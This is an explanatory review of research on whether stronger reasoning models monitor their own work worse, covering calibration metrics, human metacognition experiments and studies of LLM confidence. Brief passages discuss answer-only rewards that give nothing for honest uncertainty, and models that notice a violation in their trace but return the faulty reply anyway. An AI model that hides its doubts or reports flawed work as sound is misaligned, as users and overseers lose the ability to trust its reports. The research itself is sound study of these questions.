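# Does stronger task performance trade off against self-monitoring in reasoning models?

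## What is self-monitoring, and how is it measured apart from task skill?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it gives a final answer. This working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It may run from a few lines to many pages, and the model can use it to try an approach, abandon it, check a sum or reread the question. Many reasoning models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how long they work before they answer. For example, Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 at its default setting, "medium".

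Much of models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, sample many attempts, and adjust the model to make attempts with a correct final answer more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the model expresses doubt or confidence, and an honest "I don't know" gets none. So the changes that make a model stronger might also make it a worse judge of its own work.

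Self-monitoring is a model's tracking of its own work, shown in three behaviours. A model flags uncertainty when it gives a low confidence figure or says that it does not know. It checks constraints when it compares its response with explicit requirements, such as a 200-word limit or a ban on commas. It notices violations when it says, for example, that its 260-word response is over the limit. Psychologists use "metacognition" for the wider ability to assess and regulate one's own thinking, and language model researchers have borrowed the term. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition. Some researchers use the word for a model's belief that it knows something, and others for almost any reflection and revision. The three behaviours are narrower than metacognition, but an experimenter can count them.

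### Monitoring and control

The basic terms come from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide cognitive processes into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a running model of that work. They call the flow of information to the meta-level monitoring, and the flow back, which starts, continues or stops something at the object level, control. Control gives the meta-level no information about the object level, so a system that controls itself needs monitoring as a separate component.

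Monitoring can work even when control fails. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike mechanism" that has information about a system but no power over it. A language model can end up in the same position. Suppose a user wants a reply without commas. One model may note in its trace that the draft contains two commas, then return the draft unchanged. Another may never mention the commas. The user receives the same faulty reply from both, but the first model needs better control, while the second needs better monitoring.

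Errors in monitoring also cause errors in control. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would get everything right on the coming test, but they then recalled 49% of the items. Their decision to stop studying was reasonable given how well they thought they had learned the items, but they had overestimated their learning.

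Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds as data that might be distorted, rather than as accurate descriptions. The same approach suits language models. A stated confidence of 80% deserves belief only if answers given with that confidence are right about 80% of the time. Servajean and Servajean accordingly make no claim about whether a model has "genuine" self-monitoring or mimics it. For someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, what matters is how well the stated confidence predicts that the answer is right.

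Self-monitoring also differs from monitoring by outsiders. Developers and other programs read reasoning traces to find out what a model is doing, and monitorability is how well they can do so. A model might track its errors well without showing this in the trace, or it might never notice the many errors in its trace that any reader would spot at once.

### What a trade-off would be

People who say that performance "trades off" against self-monitoring may mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

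A trade-off may mean that stronger models monitor themselves less than weaker ones. To test this, researchers need to give many models the same questions and use a monitoring score that does not depend on accuracy. Even a clear result would not identify the cause, because models from different companies differ in size, data, training and style of response all at once. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, compared 20 models and described their ranks for accuracy and monitoring as largely inverted, but also reported a correlation of 0.16 between the two scores, which is close to zero. Cacioli lists three explanations that the data cannot distinguish: the two abilities may really trade off in the best models, training that raises accuracy may weaken the link between confidence and correctness, or model families may respond differently to the wording of the test.

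Marking errors can create a false trade-off. Another Cacioli paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), originally reported that ranking four small models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. The July 2026 version withdraws that finding. The automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's because it failed to recognize correct answers inside longer sentences, and some models give wordier answers than others. With better marking, the rank correlation weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on one set of questions and to zero on a second set. The battery paper had cited the original result as independent support for its own inverted ranking, and it no longer has that support.

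The claim may instead be that a model monitors itself less after being trained for performance than it did before. Testing this requires comparing the same model before and after that training, on the same questions. Ideally, a second copy would be trained for equally long with a different reward, to help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of further training in general. Comparing a company's reasoning and non-reasoning models is a poor substitute if they differ in other ways.

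Finally, the claim may be about reasoning effort, meaning that the same trained model monitors itself less when it reasons for longer. This is the easiest comparison to control, because the model's parameters stay fixed and only the effort setting or token budget changes. The experimenter must vary these directly, because models tend to write longer traces on harder questions. If the experimenter only sorts traces by length, any difference in monitoring may come from question difficulty.

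These claims can be true in any combination. For instance, training might make a model worse at flagging its errors at every setting, while longer reasoning in the trained model recovers some of the loss.

### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

Most measures of monitoring start from a table of four counts, described by Fleming and Lau (2014) in *How to measure metacognition*. The table counts correct and incorrect answers, each given with high or low confidence. It also works for constraints if "obeyed" and "broken" replace "correct" and "incorrect". Fleming and Lau separate two properties of confidence. Bias is its overall level, and metacognitive sensitivity is how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so someone can be very confident in every answer and have no sensitivity.

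Expected calibration error compares stated confidence with the actual share of correct answers. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − mean confidence in bin|

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers, a common enough choice. Zero is perfect.

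The Brier score does not use bins. It is the mean of (*f* − *c*)² over all answers, where *f* is the stated probability of being right and *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Fleming and Lau give its standard decomposition, *O* + *C* − *R*. *O* is the share correct times the share wrong. *C* is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the levels of confidence. *R*, the resolution, measures how far accuracy at each level of confidence departs from overall accuracy. *O* does not depend on confidence. It is 0.25 for a model that gets half its answers right and 0.09 for one that gets 90% right, so a model's Brier score can improve through skill alone.

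AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures sensitivity. The curve plots the share of correct answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) uses the equivalent definition for uncertainty, the probability that a random wrong answer has the higher uncertainty. A value of 0.5 means that confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

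The three measures can disagree badly. Cacioli imagines one model that states 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right, and another that gets 80% right, stating 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The first has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. The second has an AUROC of 1 but a calibration error of 0.16, because all its answers at 95% are right and all those at 60% are wrong. Their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.074. Someone choosing by calibration error would therefore pick the first model, even though its confidence is useless for finding mistakes. Servajean and Servajean describe a respondent with perfect sensitivity but very poor calibration, who gives 100% to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one.

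Readers need sensitivity to know which answers to check, and calibration if they have to act on the confidence figure itself, for example when weighing the odds of a serious mistake.

### d', meta-d' and the M-ratio

None of these scores measures how much self-monitoring we could reasonably expect from a system given its skill at the task. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychophysics, offers a way to estimate this.

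It begins with task skill. Take a task with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it also labels positive. Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give z values of about 1 and −1, hence a d' of about 2. At chance d' is 0. The theory behind the formula is that each sentence produces some inner quantity of evidence, that the two kinds of sentence produce two overlapping bell curves of it, and that d' is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations.

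Confidence should come from the same evidence. An observer ought to feel sure when the evidence lies far from the dividing line and unsure when it lies close. For any given d', therefore, the theory fixes how well an ideal observer's confidence could separate its correct answers from its errors. Meta-d' turns this round. The researcher takes the confidence ratings that a system actually produced and finds the d' that an ideal observer would have needed to produce them. As meta-d' and d' are in the same units, one can divide:

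M-ratio = meta-d' ÷ d'

Metacognitive efficiency is metacognitive sensitivity relative to what task performance would allow. It can be measured by the M-ratio, which is meta-d' divided by d'. With a d' of 2 and a meta-d' of 1.4, the M-ratio is 0.7, which Fleming and Lau interpret as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the confidence rating. A ratio of 1 is ideal. The ratio can exceed 1 when the system picks up further information after its decision, as may happen with models that can go back over an answer in their trace before they rate it.

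The M-ratio assumes a choice between two answers, but most questions that people put to language models are open-ended. A researcher can relabel open answers as "correct" and "incorrect" and calculate the ratio anyway, but Cacioli argues that d' and meta-d' then come from the same table of counts, which keeps their ratio close to 1 however well the model monitors itself. Cacioli's replacement, based on information theory, divides the information that confidence gives about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. A score of 0 means that confidence gives no information about correctness, and 1 means that it predicts correctness perfectly. This measure works for any kind of question. It adjusts for the proportion of right and wrong answers but, unlike meta-d', does not model task skill.

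### Why skill gets into the score

Sensitivity tends to rise with skill even when self-monitoring hasn't changed, because of guessing. Fleming and Lau take the extreme case of someone who performs a two-choice task purely by chance. Half the answers are right, but only by luck, so introspection can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, extends the point to everyone else, arguing that the worse someone is at a task, the more of their answers are guesses and the lower their AUROC has to be.

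One can calculate the size of the effect for an ideal observer, whose M-ratio is 1 by definition, on an evenly balanced two-choice task.

| d' | Share of answers correct | Ideal observer's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

An AUROC of 0.75 would therefore be higher than the available evidence allows in the top row and rather poor in the bottom row. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) found the same pattern in people. It tested 17 measures on data from three experiments in which people made two-way choices of varying difficulty. From the hardest condition to the easiest, AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations and meta-d' by 2.47. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

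Dividing by d' removes most of this dependence on performance but leaves a smaller one in the opposite direction. In Rahnev's data, the M-ratio fell by 0.18 standard deviations as the task got easier. Guggenmos analysed a shared archive of confidence experiments with 6,912 participants and concluded that no current measure is independent of performance. In that archive, the M-ratio, which is typically around 0.8, dropped by 0.08 for each additional unit of d'. Dayan (2023) also lists this remaining dependence as a drawback of the measure in *Metacognitive Information Theory*.

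Guggenmos obtained a similar shape in simulation by adding a constant amount of noise to the confidence report while task skill varied. The M-ratio rose as performance improved from chance, then slowly declined from about 80% correct. This may be because the same noise in the report obscures a larger share of the evidence for the decision as that evidence gets cleaner. Guggenmos also describes an experiment by Bang and colleagues in which people practised a perceptual task for several days, and their perception improved while their metacognitive efficiency fell. This looks just like a trade-off caused by training, and Bang and colleagues' model also predicts it if practice reduces the noise in perception but not the noise in confidence reports.

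If language models resemble people here, AUROC will tend to hide a trade-off, so if a model gets better at its task and its AUROC still falls, this bias is unlikely to explain the fall. The M-ratio will tend to show a trade-off where none exists, so a small decline in a stronger model is weak evidence of one. The two measures can also disagree. Servajean and Servajean compared Mistral-Medium-2508 telling spoken sentences from written ones with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judging sentiment. Mistral had the higher M-ratio but the lower AUROC and d'.

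Varying difficulty can also make a model seem better at self-monitoring than it is. Suppose half of a test consists of easy questions, of which a model gets 90% right, and half of hard ones, of which it gets 30% right. The model states 90% confidence on every easy question and 30% on every hard one. Its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is high, at 0.81. Yet its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either half. It reflects only which questions are hard, which an outsider could judge without seeing the model's answers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) deals with this by having the system attempt each task several times and comparing confidence only between successful and failed attempts at the same task. The model in this example would score 0.5 on that within-task AUROC.

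### Two models and one hundred questions

A hypothetical example shows how much a comparison of self-monitoring depends on the metric. Two models answer the same hundred questions and may flag any answer as doubtful. Model A gets 60 right. It flags 30 of its 40 errors and 12 of its 60 correct answers. Model B gets 90 right. It flags 5 of its 10 errors and 9 of its 90 correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B | Better |
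|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 90 | B |
| Share of errors flagged | 75% | 50% | A |
| Share of correct answers flagged | 20% | 10% | B |
| Difference between those two shares | 55 points | 40 points | A |
| AUROC of the flag | 0.78 | 0.70 | A |
| Share of flags that fall on errors | 71% | 36% | A |
| Uncertainty about correctness that the flag removes | 23% | 13% | A |
| Errors without a flag | 10 | 5 | B |
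| Error rate among answers without a flag | 17% | 6% | B |

In the battery, the model must choose to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Cacioli's score, called "withdraw delta", is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of correct answers withdrawn. A model that keeps everything or withdraws everything scores zero. The score is simple and works for any kind of question, but it measures only the model's decisions. A model that keeps all its answers may not detect its errors, or may detect them and fail to act. Cacioli describes such models as "consistent with monitoring without control", but they are equally consistent with no monitoring at all.

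Whether B, the stronger model, is worse at self-monitoring depends on the measure. B is less likely to flag a given error, since it misses half of its errors and A misses a quarter. But B is better for someone who relies on the unflagged answers, because only five of them are wrong, compared with ten of A's. If a human reviewer checks every flagged answer and corrects the wrong ones, the reviewer has 42 answers to check with A and ends up with 90 correct. With B, the reviewer has 14 to check and ends up with 95 correct. B already gets 90 correct without a reviewer, as many as A does with one.

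Comparing A and B on efficiency gives yet another result, which depends on the kind of question. If every question had offered just two options, 60% correct would be close to guessing, and an ideal observer at that level could reach an AUROC of only about 0.58. A could then have reached 0.78 only by gaining further information after answering. B would be near its ceiling, because an ideal observer that got 90% correct and flagged half its errors would leave about 91% of its correct answers unflagged, and B leaves 90%. With open questions there is no such ceiling, and A's results are possible.

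The comparison is also uncertain because B made only ten errors. If a model flags five errors out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true flagging rate runs from about 19% to 81%, which includes A's 75%. This problem is worse for stronger models because they make fewer errors to study. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) treats its meta-d' results as exploratory partly because accuracy was close to the maximum in several conditions. Testing self-monitoring in strong models therefore requires harder questions or a very large number of them.

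Now suppose that B is A after further training, which has corrected 30 of A's 40 errors. A had flagged 25 of those 30. It had also flagged five of the ten errors that remain, and B flags the same five. The share of errors flagged has dropped from 75% to 50%, even though the model flags the remaining errors exactly as it did before. The share fell because training corrected a larger proportion of the flagged errors than of the unflagged ones. A real loss of self-monitoring could produce the same two percentages. To tell the two cases apart, one has to check whether the model has stopped flagging any of the questions it got wrong both before and after training.

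## Do people monitor themselves worse when a task absorbs them?

People sometimes monitor themselves worse when a task absorbs them, though less reliably than one might expect. The idea that performance might crowd out self-monitoring comes from ordinary experience, since people deep in a problem forget instructions and overlook their own slips. Psychologists have tested it with measures that separate monitoring from skill. Some of their experiments roughly match the comparisons that matter for models: stronger versus weaker performers, before versus after training, and short versus long thinking.

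### A second task

Judging one's own work takes attention, so a task that uses up attention ought to make that judgement worse. Maniscalco and Lau (2015), in *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, tested this on two groups of Columbia University students and analysed data from 22 students in one group and 29 in the other. Each trial began with one or four letters, which the student had to remember and put in alphabetical order. Two patches of visual noise then appeared for 33 milliseconds. The student said which patch contained a striped pattern, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and then answered a question about the reordered letters.

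Remembering four letters lowered both d' (task skill) and meta-d' (how well confidence tracks accuracy), but the M-ratio, which adjusts meta-d' for skill, did not fall significantly. Maniscalco and Lau found a clearer effect when they separated letter strings that were already nearly in order from scrambled ones.

| Letters to remember | d', first experiment | M-ratio, first experiment | d', second experiment | M-ratio, second experiment |
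|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.88 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 0.68 |
| Four, nearly in order | 1.61 | 0.71 | 1.59 | 0.71 |
| Four, scrambled | 1.63 | 0.54 | 1.84 | 0.46 |

Students with scrambled letters detected the stripes about as well as those with ordered ones, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. They were less confident when correct and more confident when wrong than on the one-letter trials, while their average confidence hardly changed. The M-ratio tends to fall as skill rises, but at the rate Guggenmos found, the higher d' for scrambled strings in the second experiment would account for only about 0.02 of the 0.25 drop. The result still calls for caution because each student's ratio for scrambled strings rested on only about 100 trials in the first experiment and 50 in the second. Scrambling also made no difference to speed or accuracy on the letter question,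 so nothing else in the data confirms that those trials were harder.

*Resilience of perceptual metacognition in a dual-task paradigm* (Konishi, Compain and colleagues, 2020) found no loss of self-monitoring when people did two tasks at once. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots and judged whether the white ones were drifting up or down, whether red or blue ones were more numerous, or both, and rated their confidence in every answer. Across four experiments with 87 people, doing both tasks slowed the answers and made the colour judgements less sensitive. The M-ratio for motion went from about 0.67 to 0.62, which was not a significant change, and for colour it rose from about 0.69 to 0.86. AUROC showed no loss either. Konishi and colleagues checked whether slower responses, greater motivation or more varied difficulty explained the rise, and none did.

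A higher M-ratio (meta-d'/d') need not mean better monitoring. In *Cognitive Control and Metacognition* (2026), conflicting information raised the ratio by lowering d' without lowering meta-d' overall. A drop in d' is less likely to explain the dots result, because three of the four experiments adjusted the difficulty to keep accuracy near 78%.

The type of second task seems to matter more than whether there is one. Holding four ordered letters in memory did not impair self-monitoring in Maniscalco and Lau's experiments, and a memory load left metacognitive efficiency unchanged in *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement* (2022). *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (2020) compared people doing only one task with people who also had to judge mental states or do one of two control tasks. Metacognitive efficiency (M-ratio) differed across these conditions,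 but neither control task lowered it significantly.

Konishi's group did find that people monitored themselves worse when the work was longer and more varied. In *Multitasking costs on metacognition in a triple-task paradigm* (2021), people followed a moving dot with a mouse, classified shapes that flashed on the screen, and listened for digits that matched the one two places earlier. About every 15 seconds they estimated how well they had done. When they did all three tasks at once, their estimates followed their performance less closely on every task (partial η² = 0.17, a large effect by convention). They kept the mouse on the dot as well as before (45% of the time against 43%), but 14 of the 17 people analysed became worse at judging how well they were tracking it.

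Being busy does not by itself weaken self-monitoring. People monitored themselves worse when they had to rearrange material in their heads, or when they had to keep a running record of their performance instead of rating one decision just after making it. Working through a long proof requires both the rearranging and the running record.

### Missed events

The best-known evidence that people miss things when they concentrate comes from research on "inattentional blindness", the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans, and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists missed it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes eye-tracking data showing that more than half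 of those 20 had looked straight at the gorilla.

All 25 people without medical training also missed the gorilla, so the experiment is no evidence that expertise made the radiologists more likely to miss it. The study measures noticing in general, not whether radiologists catch mistakes in their own work. It is relevant to self-monitoring only because a broken instruction may also lie outside the focus of attention.

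Expertise makes little difference on average. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected object. The odds ratio was 1.33, with a confidence interval from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are consistent with an effect in either direction.

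But experts can miss more than novices when an object resembles something they have learned to ignore. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid gorillas in fingerprints and compared 40 professional analysts with 40 novices. The analysts matched 93% of prints correctly, against 69% for the novices. However, only 2 of 20 analysts detected a large gorilla formed from thickened ridges, compared with 9 of 20 novices, even though the analysts spent about twice as long on that pair of prints. Analysts learn to disregard thickened ridges because differences in pressure often cause them. The two groups did not differ significantly in detecting a small gorilla at the edge of the print. The difference for the large gorilla is also not significant if one counts only people who mentioned it before the experimenter's follow-up questions.

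Surgical displays offer a more direct test of whether improving performance reduces noticing. In one experiment that Hults and colleagues review, surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope through a model cadaver. An overlay showing the outlines of hidden anatomy made their navigation more accurate, but only 1 of the 15 people using it noticed either a stray screw or a misplaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of 17 using a standard display. When another team showed surgeons a video of an operation, the overlay made no difference to what they noticed, but counting instrument movements did. Only 3 of 39 noticed a swab at the edge of the picture while counting, compared with 16 of 34 without that task. People using the overlay in the first experiment may therefore have noticed less because of the extra work of using the display.

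These counts also depend on what people are willing to report. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues ran five experiments with 25,000 people (*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 2025). In one, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual when a red line appeared beside the figure they were judging. When these people had to choose which side the line had been on, 63.6% were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Participants were generally reluctant to say "yes". Some apparent failures to notice are therefore partly failures to report, and yes-or-no answers alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

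### Rules that people remember and do not follow

Losing track of an instruction is closer to the problem with models. Duncan calls one form of this "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but make no attempt to follow it. According to *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample*, his group first devised a test of goal neglect for patients with frontal lobe damage, then found it in the general population too.

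Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, gave 88 adults two tasks with five rules each. Animal pictures or coloured shapes appeared for two seconds each, and the rules determined which key to press. Participants had to explain correctly how to respond under every rule before they could begin. Even so, in 28% of cases people responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials where a rule applied, and in 65% of those cases they could still state the rule at the end.

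This does not establish monitoring without control, because remembering a rule afterwards does not show that someone noticed breaking it. The experiment did not measure whether participants noticed. A person might know the rule throughout and never compare it with what their fingers were doing.

Better reasoners followed the rules more often, which is the opposite of a trade-off. Rule-following correlated at 0.57 with scores on a test of fluid intelligence, while four ordinary tests of short-term and working memory correlated with those scores at 0.35 to 0.45. The correlation for rule-following was the same after Duncan and colleagues excluded rules that people had forgotten. Within a person, however, difficulty did make rule-following worse. Earlier experiments by the same group found that people neglected rules more when the instructions contained more of them, even when they knew that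 some of those rules would not apply to the current block of trials. Duncan and colleagues infer that the difficulty comes from turning the whole set of instructions into a plan of action.

### Experts and familiar solutions

Past success can also distort people's judgement of a new problem. In 1942 Luchins asked volunteers to measure out quantities of water with imaginary jugs. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives the example of getting 100 units with jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the largest jug, pour off 21, and then pour off 3 twice. After five problems that could all be solved the same way, the volunteers received one that needed a different method. Many declared it impossible, though people who had skipped the first five solved it easily. Here practice damaged self-monitoring, because people took the failure of their practised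 method as proof that no solution existed.

Chess players show a subtler failure of self-monitoring. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes an experiment in which experts had to find the quickest checkmate. They found a familiar five-move mate but missed a less familiar three-move mate. They said they were looking for something faster, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first solution, so their account of their own search was wrong. Lack of skill doesn't explain the result, because other experts found the shorter mate when the familiar one was absent.

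*Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?* (2008), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found that a familiar solution reduced players' performance to the level of people three standard deviations weaker. But the strongest players were the least susceptible, so the paper gives little support to the idea that expertise itself makes thinking rigid.

How good the familiar move is also affects whether experts choose it. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices. Eight people in each group chose the familiar move when it was good but not the best, but no expert chose it when it was a blunder. The experts could check a move well enough to reject a bad one, but they had less reason to keep looking when the familiar move was acceptable. An experiment that counts only outright errors would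 miss cases where people settle for a good move and overlook a better one.

### Does asking for confidence change the work?

If self-monitoring and the task compete for the same resources, asking people to monitor themselves should hurt their work. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, review evidence that confidence ratings, thinking aloud and predictions of learning can change performance, but the size and even the direction of the effect vary across studies. *Sophisticated Statistics Cannot Compensate for Method Effects If Quantifiable Structure Is Compromised* describes a sample of senior managers who did worse on 36 reasoning puzzles when they rated their confidence after each one. It also describes experiments in which ratings helped people who were already confident and were more likely to harm those who were not.

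The wording of a confidence question may cause the change in performance. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (2019), Double and Birney asked some participants for a rating unrelated to the task, but used the word "confident" in the question. Their performance changed even though they didn't need to examine their answers. Rephrasing a genuine confidence question without the word removed the effect. This suggests that the question affects people by reminding them how capable they think they are, rather than by using up attention.

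The effect is also far from universal. *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children's Academic Assessment Performance?* followed 795 primary-school children through six rounds of testing and found that rating confidence made no difference to their scores in Chinese or mathematics. According to *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (2024), ratings given after the answer have typically affected accuracy in complex reasoning but had little or no effect in simple perceptual tasks. If introspection always impaired performance by the same amount, the effect would not vary this much between tasks.

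### Does skill bring self-knowledge?

Kruger and Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that less skilled people also assess themselves less accurately. They tested people on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them how they had done compared with others. Those in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people need the same knowledge to recognize a bad answer as to give a good one.

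Much of this pattern can arise without any difference in insight. If everyone guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, would overestimate themselves by more than 50 points. The top quarter, who average about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by more than 20. Krueger and Mueller made a similar objection in 2002, attributing the pattern to regression to the mean combined with people's tendency to think they are better than average. Self-estimates only partly follow scores, so people selected for extremely low scores will usually give less extreme estimates, and bad luck on the test widens the gap between their scores and their estimates.

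One remedy is to select people by one set of scores and measure their self-knowledge against another. *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) did this with matrix puzzles and rejected the dual-burden account. It measured skill on one block of puzzles, then compared people's performance on a later block with their estimates.

Another of Kruger and Dunning's results is harder to attribute to regression. They gave some participants brief training in logic, and the weakest of these became better at recognizing how poorly they had done than people without training. The training taught them to check answers as well as produce them. Luchins's volunteers had learned only a method that kept working, and they became worse at judging when it would fail. Two experiments cannot establish a rule, but these suggest that the effect of training on self-monitoring depends on whether people learn to tell right answers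 from wrong ones.

### When people stop thinking

*Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) applies the distinction between monitoring and control to problem solving. In its framework, people first judge whether a problem looks solvable. If they go on, an initial answer comes to mind with some "feeling of rightness", which tends to be stronger when the answer came easily. They accept the answer if the feeling is strong and keep thinking if it is weak. As they work, they compare their confidence with the level they want and answer once they reach it.

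The confidence people require before answering falls with time. Someone might want to be 90% sure after one minute and settle for 60% after five, then guess or give up at some limit. People who think for a long time often end with low confidence, both because hard problems take longer and because they accept less certainty as time passes. They may correctly recognize that the answer is doubtful and decide that more work isn't worth it, so their low confidence isn't evidence that thinking for longer has damaged their self-monitoring.

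Self-monitoring can fail because people judge whether an answer is right by how easily it comes to mind. Ease is a reasonable guide when easy answers are usually right, but a familiar wrong answer comes easily too. The framework helps explain why a chess player might stop searching properly after finding a good move, and why advice to think longer helps little if the first answer already feels right.

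### From people to models

The human experiments show that abilities that usually go together can separate. A person can remember a rule without following it, detect something without reporting it, or perform as well as before while their confidence predicts their accuracy less well. Experimenters can test whether the same abilities separate in a model without assuming that it thinks like a person. They can also borrow the methods, for example by asking both whether a response broke any instructions and which ones it broke, or by running the same questions with and without a request for confidence.

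The causes of the human results apply less readily to reasoning models. Explanations of those results mostly rest on limited attention and working memory. A student who alphabetizes letters has to hold them in mind, but a reasoning model can write them in its trace. The model can also refer to the exact words of its instructions at every step, as long as they fit in its context window. Dual-task experiments take people's attention away from the original task, whereas greater reasoning effort gives a model more computation for the same task. From this analogy alone, longer reasoning should help self-monitoring.

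If a model fails to monitor itself, the reason must lie in how it works or how developers trained it. A model that ignores a word limit after pages of reasoning may make poor use of text far back in its input, or developers may have trained it with a reward that didn't depend on the limit. Goal neglect in people resembles both problems, so it can't tell us which one a model has. A 2026 experiment gave people and models the same unanswerable questions. Such comparisons can show whether people and models behave alike, but finding the cause in a model requires changing its training or its input.

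## Does reasoning make a model's stated confidence more accurate?

Reasoning models usually state their confidence more accurately than similar models that answer more directly. The gains are large on multi-step problems and less reliable on factual recall. Stated confidence can become less accurate when a model that already reasons gets more time, or when a task depends on the model's most confident judgements being right. Several studies from 2025 appear to contradict each other, mostly because they measured different things.

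### Related models with and without reasoning

The most favourable results come from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Two of the six datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contained factual questions, and the other four contained mathematical and non-mathematical multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Each model answered 1,000 questions per dataset, assessed its confidence in each answer, and chose one of ten bands from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on calibration error, Brier score and AUROC alike.

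Greater skill does not fully explain this advantage. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57% of questions correctly and its non-reasoning counterpart GLM-4 answered 64%, yet GLM-Z1 had the lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Since AUROC tends to rise with skill, GLM-Z1's higher AUROC despite its lower accuracy is good evidence of better self-monitoring.

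In the three exceptions, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues found that non-reasoning models often used just two levels of confidence, 95% when their answer was among the options and 85% when it was not and they had to pick the nearest one. They call this an unearned advantage. But a result that matches none of the options is a real sign of error, and a model that lowers its confidence in response would help a user decide which answers to check.

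Most of these pairs are separately trained models, so they may differ in more than reasoning. Two further tests avoid this. Qwen3 can run with its reasoning mode on or off, and its stated confidence was considerably more accurate with the mode on. Yoon and colleagues also got three non-reasoning models to reason slowly by putting three worked examples from a reasoning model into the prompt. The table gives the results on TriviaQA, without and then with slow reasoning.

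| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.9% → 70.9% | 0.135 → 0.091 | 0.714 → 0.784 |
| GLM-4-32B | 78.3% → 80.0% | 0.150 → 0.029 | 0.631 → 0.796 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 72.8% → 70.8% | 0.118 → 0.096 | 0.712 → 0.798 |

Accuracy barely changed, while AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.17. Copying a more cautious tone from the examples could have reduced the calibration error, but lowering every confidence figure by the same amount would not change AUROC.

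### What the trace contributes

To find out which parts of the reasoning help, Yoon and colleagues edited the traces of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it for an answer and a confidence rating based on the edited traces. Removing the passage in which the model discussed its own confidence made little difference. On TriviaQA, calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.063 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.763. Removing the alternatives and the backtracking, so that the trace led directly to its answer, had a much larger effect, raising calibration error to 0.161 and lowering AUROC to 0.734.

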